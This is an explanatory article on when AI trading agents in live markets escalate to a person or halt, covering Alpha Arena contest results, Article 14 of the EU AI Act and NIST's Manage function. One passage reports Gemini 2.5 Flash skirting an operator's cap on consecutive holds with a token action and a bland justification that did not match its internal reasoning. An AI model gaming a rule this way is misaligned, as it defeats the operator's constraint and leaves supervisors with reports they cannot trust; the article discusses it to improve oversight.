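# When an AI agent trading in live markets must ask a person, and when it must stop

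## Understanding how an AI agent trades and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools. In financial markets the goal is usually profit within some limit on risk, and the tools let the agent read prices and news, place and cancel orders, and check what the account holds. Computer programs have traded on exchanges for decades, mostly by following rules programmers wrote in advance. The newer agents run on large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and decide each step as they go. Some, called continuously acting agents, keep acting for hours or days without waiting for a person's request or approval.

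Whoever runs an AI trading agent must decide beforehand when it must ask a person and when it must stop trading. The best-known general texts on the subject are the AI Act, a law that the European Union adopted in 2024, and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Both call for human oversight, but neither gives a figure that a trading desk could enter into its software. Securities rules from the era of older trading programs come closer to providing one. The requirements in all these texts and rules have to be applied at some point along the path that an order travels.

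### The life of an order

The examples use an invented account that holds $10 million in US shares. One agent manages the account, and one person supervises it. The agent sends 2,000 orders a day, averaging $5,000 each, during the 390-minute regular US trading session. The account's daily volatility is 1%, so the standard deviation of its daily change in value is about $100,000.

On average, the agent sends an order every 11.7 seconds, and in a day it trades an amount equal to the whole account. No single order matters much. If the agent spent $5,000 on a share that went to zero, it would lose a twentieth of the amount the account's value moves on an ordinary day. A run of orders matters more, because an agent that wrongly kept buying at its normal pace would build an unwanted $1 million position in 39 minutes.

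Suppose the agent wants to buy 50 shares of one company at $100.

| Stage | What happens | What a program can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market data | Software gathers prices, news and the account's holdings into the model's prompt | Reject late, missing or absurd data | Remove a source or change the instructions |
| Decision | The model returns an order: buy 50 shares at $100 or less | Hold the order and ask a person | Approve, change or refuse it |
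| Risk check | Software outside the model compares the order with the account's limits | Block the order | Set the limits beforehand |
| Broker | The broker runs its own checks and sends the order to an exchange | Refuse the order or cut off the agent | Ask the broker to cut off the agent |
| Exchange | The order trades at once or waits for a seller | Cancel it while it waits, or suspend trading in the share | Cancel it, if quick enough |
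| Fill | A seller's order matches it, which completes the trade | Almost nothing | Ask the exchange to annul an obvious error, under narrow rules |
| Position | The account holds 50 more shares, and the next prompt lists them | Sell if the price reaches a preset level | Sell, hedge or keep them |

The checks at the third stage are pre-trade limits, which block an order before it reaches the market, for instance because of its size or price. A limit enforced in code between the model and the broker applies whatever the model returns, but the model may not follow a limit that is only written in its prompt.

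It also matters whether an order has been filled. Before the fill, stepping in means missing a trade at worst. Afterwards the shares are in the account, and selling them takes another trade at whatever price the market then offers. A kill function, which immediately cancels an agent's open orders and blocks new ones, therefore does not close positions the agent already holds.

One real order followed the same path with no person involved. It was placed in Alpha Arena, a series of contests in which the US startup Nof1 gives language models real money to trade. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces the record of the trade, which was made by Claude, Anthropic's model. Every two to three minutes, software sent Claude prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, and Claude sent back an action. At 10:10 New York time on 19 October 2025,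 with $10,259 in the account, Claude returned an instruction to buy 0.62 bitcoin through a perpetual future, a contract that follows an asset's price and never expires. It used 20 times leverage, putting down about a twentieth of the position's value. The order filled at $108,026, making the position worth about $67,000, or six and a half times the account.

Claude's output also contained an exit plan: sell at $106,361 to limit the loss, sell at $111,000 to take the profit, and abandon the trade if a momentum indicator fell below 40. It estimated the money at risk at $997, close to the loss of about $1,032 before fees that the lower exit would have produced from the actual fill price. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the software consulted the model 443 times, and the model kept the position each time. Then the price crossed $111,000 and an automatic order closed the trade for a gain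 of roughly $1,840 before fees.

In that record, the account also held about $12,400 of another cryptocurrency, XRP, with its own planned exit prices. The record lists order numbers for both of the bitcoin position's exits but has −1 in those fields for XRP. This probably means that no XRP exit order was waiting at the exchange and that the agent's software had to monitor the price and close the position itself. If so, switching off the agent would also have left the XRP position unprotected.

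### Asking, watching and stopping

A human in the loop must approve an action before the agent takes it, while a human on the loop watches the agent act and can intervene. In the invented account, keeping a human in the loop would require one supervisor to give 2,000 approvals a day. Alpha Arena's first season used neither arrangement because its rules barred people from intervening.

The two arrangements can be used in the same account. Routine orders go straight through, while the rest are subject to an escalation threshold, which is a stated condition under which the agent must refer a decision to a person, such as an order ten times the usual size. Escalation delays that decision, but the agent can continue its other trades in the meantime unless someone has decided otherwise.

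A halt criterion is a stated condition under which a person or a program stops the agent's trading, such as a loss of a given size since the morning. A pause is a temporary halt that ends when a set condition is met, such as when a price feed that failed has run normally again for ten minutes. A halt without such a condition lasts until someone decides to restart the agent.

Many of these conditions need something to measure, and the agent's own confidence seems easy to use. Nof1 required every model to attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to its actions. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, routinely gave the highest scores and OpenAI's GPT-5 the lowest. The scores appeared to have no connection with trading results, although Qwen finished first that season and GPT-5 last. One contest among six models is too little evidence on which to base a confidence threshold.

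### What a language model changes

A simple trading algorithm might buy whenever a share's 20-day average price rises above its 50-day average. It sends the same order every time it is given the same prices, so a tester can replay a bad day and find the faulty line of code. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent financial system*, describe early rule-based systems as generally easy to interpret, but rigid and in need of a lot of human supervision. They note that autonomous programs have long done high-frequency trading, but they regard the combination of planning, long-term memory and outside tools as new. With this combination, an agent can analyse data and write, test and revise code that creates other agents.

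Because a language model works from text, its behaviour depends on wording, unlike that of a moving-average rule. In early versions of its prompt, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest and said so. Several models still read them in the opposite order, which makes a falling market look like a rising one. Using both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made some models hesitate. Orders based on such a misreading can still be the right size, near the market price and within every pre-trade limit, so a supervisor who sees only orders has little evidence of the error.

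A supervisor can also read the agent's explanations, but these can mislead too. In one test, Nof1 allowed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash no more than three "hold" actions in a row. The model's internal reasoning contained complaints about the cap. It then issued an action for setting a new trading plan, with a bland one-line justification in the required field, and went back to holding. This technically complied with the rule. The test involved one model in one experimental set-up, and the stakes were trivial, but the visible justification did not match the internal reasoning, and in many systems supervisors see only the justification.

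Some agents also change themselves. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop in which an agent perceives the market, consults its memory, reasons, and sends orders under risk constraints, with the results feeding back into later decisions. The survey uses "self-evolution" for updates that the agent manages itself and retains from one decision to the next. In the structural form, those updates alter the strategy's code, the procedure for making updates, or the way the system is organised. Such a change does not pass through the broker or the exchange, so none of the controls in the table above would catch it until it produced an order, and limits chosen for the old strategy may not suit the new one.

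Replaying history, the usual way to test a strategy, works poorly here too. A model asked in 2026 to trade through March 2020 has already been trained on what happened that month, according to a Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor (2026). An operator therefore can't simply replay an old crash to learn how an agent behaves in one and where to set the halt criteria. This is a large part of the reason for testing agents in live markets.

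### What agents do in markets in late 2026

Big financial firms already use language models to read news, draft memos and detect fraud. ThinkAdvisor found in May 2026 that "human in the loop" was still the motto for trading real money. Trading firms mostly keep autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research, according to *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech (Breeden, 2026). One exception is Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund driven by a language model.

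Predictions about trading by AI agents differ. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. A month earlier, Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, quoted Alex Svanevik, head of the crypto analytics firm Nansen, who thinks trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. Both the traders and Svanevik have a commercial interest in what they predict.

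Alpha Arena provides harder evidence, but less than its publicity suggests. The fullest account of its completed rounds is Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article dated 27 November.

| | Season 1 | Season 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When | 17 days from 18 October 2025 | About two weeks from 20 November 2025 |
| Traded | Crypto perpetual futures | Synthetic tokens following US technology shares and the Nasdaq index |
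| Stakes | $10,000 for each of six models | $10,000 for each of eight models in each of four contests, $320,000 in all |
| Results in profit | 2 of 6 | 6 of 32 |
| Overall | A loss of about 28% | A loss of about a third |
| Best result | Qwen3-Max, up 22.32% | Grok 4.20, up 34.59% in one contest and 12.11% across all four |

In Season 1, the only other model to make money was DeepSeek v3.1, which gained 4.89%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.81%, Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.71% and GPT-5 lost 62.66%. Season 1.5 included a baseline contest, one with strict stop-losses, one that showed each model how its rivals were doing, and one that lifted the limits on leverage. ThinkAdvisor describes the models as trading US tech stocks, but according to Sina's more detailed report, they traded tokens on a platform called trade.xyz, where liquidity and settlement differ from those of an ordinary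 share account. Neither season closely matches the invented account.

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* draws too strong a conclusion from 17 days of highly leveraged trading. Season 1 had no buy-and-hold comparison, and the models might have ranked differently in another fortnight. Still, models in other contests also had weak results. The blog Flat Circle, cited by ThinkAdvisor, followed 11 trading arenas. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Academic results are hard to compare with these because only 47 of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely came with explicit transaction costs, and fees dominated the results in Nof1's early trials.

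For someone setting thresholds, the models' trading behavior is more useful than their returns. Qwen made 43 trades in all of Season 1 and mostly held cash. In the Season 1.5 contest where models could see their rivals' standings, it made 1,418 trades, roughly a hundred a day, while Grok 4.20 made 158 under the same prompt. An alarm for unusual activity tuned on Qwen's Season 1 trading would have gone off almost continuously in that contest. Differences between models may also grow as the task becomes more continuous. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, on agents trading in real time, reports wider performance gaps when models had to keep interpreting a changing market and adapting to it.

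All the Alpha Arena results come from late-2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Season 2 is due to add web search, longer reasoning and multi-step action, but it had not begun when Sina reported on it, so Alpha Arena doesn't yet show how late-2026 models trade. Private results may never appear. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argued in remarks quoted by ThinkAdvisor that when agents' strategies start working, outsiders won't hear about it for a while. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said in the same report that simply handing a language model money and letting it go is "not a thing yet". His company still plans to let ordinary users, few of whom will have a risk department, build their own trading agents once Season 2 has validated the approach.

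## Checking whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, and what it demands

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the EU's general rules on human oversight, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An agent that buys and sells shares or crypto for an investment account is almost certainly not one of them. "High-risk" is a legal category, and neither an agent's autonomy nor the size of its possible losses puts it there, although vendors' web pages often claim that every autonomous trading agent is high-risk.

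Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. The first covers products such as lifts and medical devices that need outside safety certification under EU law, and AI systems that serve as their safety components. The second is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including policing, education, employment and essential services. Annex III does not include securities trading, and according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive and only a formal amendment can lengthen it.

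### Which market agents fall inside

Annex III's two entries on private finance both concern decisions about individual people. Point 5(b) covers systems that judge a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score, except those used to detect fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Whether a system falls under either entry depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the person or firm that develops or commissions a system and then markets it or puts it to use under its own name.

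| What the agent does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Trades shares, bonds or crypto for an account | No | No entry in Annex III covers it |
| Rates companies before buying their bonds | No | The credit entry covers people, not companies |
| Decides how much clients may borrow against their securities | No, if it does nothing else | The Commission does not count margin credit as an essential service |
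| Picks which consumers' loan applications an investor will fund | Yes | It judges people's creditworthiness for a loan |
| Tracks the default risk of consumer loans already on the books | No, if the purpose is internal risk control | The credit decision is over |
| Prices life insurance for individual applicants | Yes | The insurance entry covers it |
| Trades electricity for a supplier | No | It does not directly protect people or equipment from physical harm |
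| Scores a firm's human traders to decide promotions | Yes | The employment entry covers evaluating workers |

The rows on loan applications, electricity and promotions are inferences from Annex III and the Commission's reasoning about similar cases. The other rows follow the draft closely.

Margin credit is the least secure of the exclusions. Point 5(b) refers to creditworthiness without limiting it to essential services. That limit comes from the heading above it and from the Act's preamble, so a court could read the point more broadly than the Commission does. Ordinary trading falls outside the point under either reading, because the agent isn't judging anyone's creditworthiness.

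Involving a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because the European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. By the same logic, removing the person doesn't make a trading agent high-risk. For a system listed in Annex III, human involvement matters only as evidence for an exemption under Article 6(3), for example because the system only prepares material for a decision. A system that profiles people cannot have that exemption.

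The vendors' own advertising could make their claim true. Suppose a company sells an "AI agent for all your financial decisions" without consistently limiting its uses. Under the draft's general principles, the European Commission would treat the intended purpose as including any high-risk use that is feasible and reasonably foreseeable, such as screening borrowers. Excluding those uses in the terms of service won't help if the rest of the marketing promotes them. Splitting the work between agents won't help either, since the Commission treats linked agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system. A firm that buys a trading agent and uses it to screen loan applicants also makes it high-risk, and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

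The Act applies to firms outside the EU only if they supply AI systems to the EU market or people in the EU use the systems' output, so it would not normally cover a US firm trading US shares for US clients. The Act defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs an agent on their own savings is therefore not a deployer, and most of the ordinary users Nof1 hopes to attract would have no oversight duties under the Act.

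Many trading agents that fall outside Annex III are still subject to EU rules on algorithmic trading, and the Commission warns that a use can be unlawful even if it isn't high-risk. Article 95 of the Act also encourages firms to apply the high-risk requirements voluntarily to other systems. An operator might do so because a client requires it by contract, or because the operator has no better checklist.

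### Effective oversight, in proportion to the risk

The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change Article 14, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, including through suitable interfaces.

For the invented account, "in use" means the trading session. If its one supervisor steps out for 15 minutes, the agent sends about 77 orders worth $385,000. A crypto agent may be in use for all 168 hours of the week, more than four full-time jobs would cover. Paragraph 1 doesn't settle whether someone has to be watching the whole time. It requires the system to be designed so that effective oversight is possible, but it contains no staffing rule.

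Paragraph 2 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Trading losses and disorderly markets are not on that list, although a large enough loss could affect somebody's rights indirectly. This paragraph alone would not require a loss limit even for a high-risk credit agent that also traded. An operator that uses Article 14 as a model for a trading agent has to replace the listed harms with those that matter in a market, such as losses to clients.

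Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technical association VDE, describes the provider's duties as design and information and the deployer's as operational. In a trading system, the provider would build the pre-trade limits and the kill function, and the deployer would set the limits for its own account and decide who is on duty. A firm that builds an agent for its own use has both roles, so it can't blame a supplier for a missing control.

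The paragraph gives no formula for matching oversight to autonomy. As a rule of thumb, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), says in its guide to Article 14 that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the checks and governance around the system must be. The guide is not binding, but it is among the most detailed from any EU authority.

AESIA is stricter about high-risk systems. It usually recommends a human in the loop, even when there are many actions to validate. It advises against a human on the loop, which it defines more narrowly than usual as a person who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. Taken literally, this advice would require a person to approve an action every 11.7 seconds in the invented account. AESIA's worked examples are an insulin pump whose doses a doctor validates and a system that proposes welfare payments to an official. In both, the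 person has time to consider each case.

### The five abilities in paragraph 4

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables them to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", so how far each item applies is open to argument.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. For a trading agent, they would need a description of the markets and conditions it was tested in and its normal range of activity. That range can be hard to state because it depends on the set-up as well as the model, as Qwen's jump in activity between Alpha Arena contests showed. The article doesn't define an anomaly or set a time limit for noticing one. It also doesn't specify how often to update the description, which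 matters for agents that revise their own strategies. AESIA advises paying special attention to training whenever there is a new version of the data or model, and an agent that rewrites its code every night would produce a new version before each session.

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Awareness alone is a weak requirement, and AESIA goes further by suggesting a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment to see whether people catch them.

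A trading firm could run its supervisor through a simulated session with 20 planted faults, such as an order ten times the usual size with a plausible reason attached. A supervisor who caught 17 would have a catch rate of 85%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be between 62% and 97%. Article 14 sets no pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that a checklist could grow indefinitely, for instance with requirements on overseers' skills or the maximum length of an oversight task, and that it remains unclear how often to re-evaluate the arrangements. The paper also warns that checklists may fall short of the Act's broader goal of reducing risk, which is a good reason to plant faults instead of asking supervisors to confirm that they have read about automation bias.

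The third ability is to interpret the system's output correctly. A trading agent's output is an order, usually with a short justification, and the Gemini test described earlier showed that a justification can differ from the reasoning behind it. A supervisor therefore needs to see the prices and holdings that went into the prompt, and what the position would be after the trade. The supervisor might then notice that the model has read a price series backwards. AESIA also recommends counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have changed the output. For a language model, that means altering one input and running the prompt again, preferably several times because the same prompt can produce different answers. The article does not specify how faithful the explanation must be or how quickly it must arrive.

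Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In trading, these are different operations with different deadlines. A supervisor can disregard a recommendation, refuse an order that the software is holding, or override a live order by cancelling it before it fills. After the fill, reversing means making an opposite trade. If the agent has wrongly bought $1 million of shares and the supervisor sells them at prices 0.5% lower, the reversal costs $5,000 before fees. Article 14 doesn't indicate whether a costly reversal is good enough or how long the chance to override must last. AESIA wants the system to record the action it proposed or took and the one the responsible person finally carried out. With such a log, a firm could at least see how often supervisors disagree with the agent and what their interventions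 cost.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This is the closest Article 14 comes to a halt criterion, but it requires a control without setting a condition for using it. Like a pre-trade limit, the control would have to sit outside the model. An automatic halt would help but probably wouldn't be enough alone, since the text requires that a person be able to intervene or stop the system.

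The Act doesn't define a safe state for a trading system. An agent that simply stops may leave positions unprotected, as would probably have happened with the XRP holding in the Nof1 record. AESIA asks for both a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring the process that the system supported, but its guide doesn't cover what should happen to open positions between deactivation and restoration.

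Article 14 sets a number only in paragraph 5, which requires at least two people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt. For all other high-risk systems, lawmakers left the number of overseers, their hours and their response times to providers and deployers.

### What the deployer must do under Article 26

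Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A trading firm is most likely to get the authority requirement wrong. A junior supervisor who must ask the portfolio manager before stopping a profitable agent lacks that authority, even with access to a stop button. Support would include cover for absences and a way to reach the broker if the firm's own controls fail.

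The deployer must also monitor the system in line with the instructions. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Serious incidents have their own reporting duty. The Act again gives no figure for when to suspend. A deployer could comply by writing "suspend if the system presents a risk" in its procedures, but the person on duty still wouldn't know when to act.

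Deployers must keep any logs the system generates automatically that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. For the invented account, six months of logs would cover roughly 250,000 orders.

If EU financial services law regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution meets the monitoring duty in Article 26 by complying with those governance rules, and it keeps the logs as part of the records that financial law requires. National financial supervisors normally enforce the high-risk rules against such firms where the AI system is directly connected with their financial services. This avoids two parallel monitoring regimes, but a bank must still assign competent overseers and cannot use a system without a stop control. A company with no duties under financial services law cannot rely on these provisions.

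### Dates, guidelines and standards

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states have yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems.

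Systems in service before the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, apart from special cases such as systems for public authorities. A borrower-screening agent that rewrites its own scoring code could therefore lose the exemption without anyone at the firm deciding to change the agent. For credit scoring, the European Commission considers existing banking rules on material model changes relevant to which changes are significant. Banks wrote their procedures under those rules for models that people change, so a firm with a self-revising agent would need to log each revision and hold back large ones until a person has reviewed them.

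The Commission's guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk are also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. These guidelines cover only classification, and separate guidelines on meeting requirements such as Article 14 are still to come.

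A European standard may supply more of the missing detail. Its draft part on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body published for comment on 7 August 2026. AESIA's guide refers to prEN 18229-1 for human oversight, but the European standards bodies have since divided the work. The May 2026 draft of part 1, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

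The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has headings on several questions that Article 14 leaves open: the reaction timeframe, overload, interventions triggered by an alert, testing automation bias and the transition to a safe state. Another heading is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters expect some high-risk systems to act too fast for a person to step in. A trading desk could use these headings as an agenda now, whether or not its agent is high-risk, but they don't specify a reaction time.

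DIN's comment period in Germany closed on 7 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary fast track for AI standards, under which a draft that gets a positive result at this stage can skip the final formal vote. Any comments then wait for the next version. Compliance with the standard will be voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists it, a high-risk system that conforms to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had been published.

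## Turning the NIST Manage function into duties for a trading agent

The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and applies to AI systems of every kind, whereas Article 14 would apply to a trading agent only if it fell into a special category. The framework has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and accountability. Map establishes what a system is for and what could go wrong, and Measure covers testing and monitoring. Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks, including switching the system off. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks the functions into 72 numbered subcategories, 13 of them under Manage, and a companion Playbook suggests actions for each.

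Most subcategories describe a well-run organisation but give no instructions. Map 1.5, for example, reads in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." To turn a line like that into a duty, a firm has to specify who does the work, by when, and what record they leave.

### Groundwork from Govern and Map

Manage depends on decisions made under the other functions. Govern 2.1 calls for documented roles and lines of communication, and Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define who oversees an AI system and how people and the system share the work. Map 3.5 calls for a defined and assessed process for human oversight. Govern 1.7 covers phasing a system out safely. For the invented account, all this could fit on one page: the supervisor's name and hours, a deputy, the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone, and the most the client is prepared to lose.

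Map 2.2 is the item most clearly written for a person using a tool. It calls for documenting how people may use and oversee a system's output, with enough information to help them decide and act. That suits a program that recommends trades. When an agent places its own trades, the supervisor's main decision is whether to let it continue, so the documentation has to help with that decision.

The framework allows for systems that change. The Playbook's entry on Manage 2.1 specifically mentions those that "self-update" in its suggestions for allocating resources. Manage also doesn't require a person to carry out the stop, so an automatic halt can count as one.

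### Deciding to deploy, then watching

Under Manage 1.1, an organisation determines whether a system achieves its purpose and whether to deploy it. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on this function, begins with the possibility that AI is the wrong solution, and Manage 2.1 adds a comparison with non-AI alternatives. For the invented account, those would include an index fund and a simple rule-based program.

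A firm would learn very little about an agent from its profits in a three-month live trial. Over 63 trading days, volatility of 1% a day adds up to a standard deviation of about 8%, or $800,000 on a $10 million account. An agent good enough to add 5% a year would earn an extra $125,000 in that time, too little to distinguish from chance. Better evidence would be whether the agent kept to its permitted trades and whether the stop control worked when someone tested it. The approval should also expire after a set period, because an agent that rewrites its strategy is no longer quite the system that the firm approved.

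Manage 4.1 calls for a post-deployment monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeal and override, incident response, recovery, change management and decommissioning. In trading, the nearest equivalent to a rejected loan applicant's appeal is a complaint from a client, the broker or the exchange, and that complaint has to reach someone who can stop the agent.

Change management is harder because the firm's staff, the agent itself and the company that supplies the language model can all change how the agent trades. Under Manage 3.2, organisations should monitor the pre-trained models they build on. For Manage 4.3, NIST suggests a database that records each change, the reason for it, and how the organisation tested and deployed it. If the agent revises its own strategy, software would have to record each revision there and save the old version. Otherwise the firm might not be able to tell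 which version placed an order.

Manage 2.3 concerns risks that nobody had identified. A firm can't set a limit on something it hasn't thought of, such as the route Gemini found around Nof1's cap on consecutive holds. The Playbook suggests continual monitoring, regular reviews of response plans, and a check that the process for deactivating the system works. A firm could turn this into a rule that the supervisor pauses the agent after five minutes of behaviour they can't explain, even if it has crossed no listed limit. The agent would place about 26 orders, worth $128,000, in that time. The rule would cause some false alarms, so it would work only if the supervisor wasn't punished for them.

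Under Manage 4.3, the firm tells the people affected about incidents and errors, and tracks its response. The Playbook adds near-misses to what the firm logs. In the invented account, many of these would be orders blocked by a pre-trade limit, which take no extra work to collect. NIST doesn't specify how soon the firm must tell clients or the broker, or how severe an incident must be before it has to tell them.

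### Applying Manage 2.4 to the invented account

The subcategory closest to a halt criterion is Manage 2.4. It calls for working mechanisms, and for people who understand their responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose "performance or outcomes" are inconsistent with their intended use. The Playbook treats superseding as bypassing, and it doesn't define disengaging. In a trading account, a reasonable reading would be:

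- **Supersede:** a person or a simpler program takes over decisions about the account.
- **Disengage:** software cancels the agent's open orders and cuts its connection to the broker, though the agent may keep running.
- **Deactivate:** the firm shuts the agent down and withdraws its login details.

In workshop slides on the framework, NIST's Jesse Dunietz lists "kill switches" among the response measures under Manage. A kill switch would disengage the trading agent, but a person or another system would still have to supersede it to look after the shares in the account.

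The Playbook's suggestions for Manage 2.4 translate into evidence that a client or auditor could ask to see.

| The Playbook suggests | The firm could show |
|---|---|
| Procedures for bypassing the system, with a backup | Instructions for running the account by hand, and the date someone last practised it |
| Incident thresholds for bypass or deactivation, reviewed regularly | A signed list of halt criteria, with past versions and reasons for changes |
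| Analysis of what a shutdown affects | A list of open orders, hedges and planned exits that depend on the agent's software |
| Preserved records | Prompts, model outputs, orders and the strategy code in use at the time of each halt |
| Root-cause analysis | A report on each halt, including false alarms |
| Criteria for redeployment | The tests a repaired agent must pass, and the name of the person who signs it off |

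A firm could produce all of this and still have a useless halt criterion, because Manage 2.4 doesn't specify what to measure. Suppose the firm measures only losses, and its agent wrongly buys $1 million of one company's shares in 39 minutes. The agent would lose nothing if the price didn't move, and only $10,000 if it fell by 1%. That is a tenth of the account's ordinary daily movement, so no sensible loss limit would catch the mistake, but a limit on the size of the position could.

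The firm also chooses the limit. The Playbook refers to "tolerance thresholds", whose values come from the risk tolerance that the firm sets under Map 1.5. Daily loss limits of $50,000 and $5 million would both be documented thresholds. But an agent working properly would lose more than $50,000 on about three days in ten, and a faulty one could lose half the account before reaching the $5 million limit.

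Measure 2.6 lists response times for failures among its safety metrics but sets no maximum. The account is exposed for the whole reaction time, from the start of a malfunction to the moment the agent stops. If the agent did nothing but buy at its normal pace, about one order would go through in a ten-second reaction time. If the only person who could stop it took half an hour to reach, about 154 orders would go through, worth $770,000.

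The framework also has no rule about who must be on duty. "The head of trading" counts as a documented role under Govern 2.1 even when that person is unavailable.

One rule could fill all four gaps. If the agent's purchases of a company's shares exceed its sales by $200,000 in a day, software cancels the agent's open orders and blocks new ones within ten seconds, and the supervisor named on that day's rota decides what to do with the shares. An agent that bought only that company's shares would reach the limit in just under eight minutes, so detection would take up nearly all of the reaction time. These figures are illustrative, and choosing real ones would require data on how the agent normally trades.

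### Why NIST leaves the numbers out

NIST has good reasons not to provide figures. Its framework also covers hospitals and employers, to which a limit on share purchases would not apply. Qwen's activity differed greatly between two Alpha Arena contests, which suggests that no single figure would suit even trading agents alone. For risk tolerance, the Playbook's entry on Manage 1.3 refers organisations to their sector's rules, and offers general risk-management methods where none exist. Securities regulators are better placed than NIST to set limits on orders.

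The drawback of NIST's framework is that a firm can almost never fail to meet it. NIST calls the Playbook "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and says organisations may borrow as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. A firm can therefore adopt the easy parts and advertise that it follows the framework. The firm also has a motive to set loose limits, since every halt may make it miss profitable trades.

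Flexibility is a good reason to set different numbers for different accounts, but not to leave the numbers out. If a firm claimed to meet Manage 2.4 but couldn't state what it measures, its limit, its reaction time and who is on duty, a client would be right to reject the claim.

### NIST's work on agents in late 2026

NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. It is doing most of its work on agents in other projects.

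| Project | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Standards, protocols and research for agents | Programme launched in early 2026, not itself a standard |
| Control overlays (COSAiS) | NIST's catalogue of security controls, adapted to AI | In development |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, applied to AI | Preliminary draft, comments due by 30 January 2026 |
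| Critical-infrastructure profile | The AI framework, applied to critical infrastructure | Concept note of 7 April 2026, a step before a draft |
| Taxonomy of attacks | Attacks on agents and ways to limit them | Draft, comments open until 18 December 2026 |
| Incident practices | Preparing for and responding to agents that exceed their instructions | Version 1.0, October 2026, voluntary |

The AI Agent Standards Initiative consists of industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that NIST also planned listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, including in finance. The identity work continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), the second post in a NIST series. Identity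 matters when an agent has to be stopped, because if five agents share one login at a broker, the broker can't cut off the faulty one without cutting off the other four.

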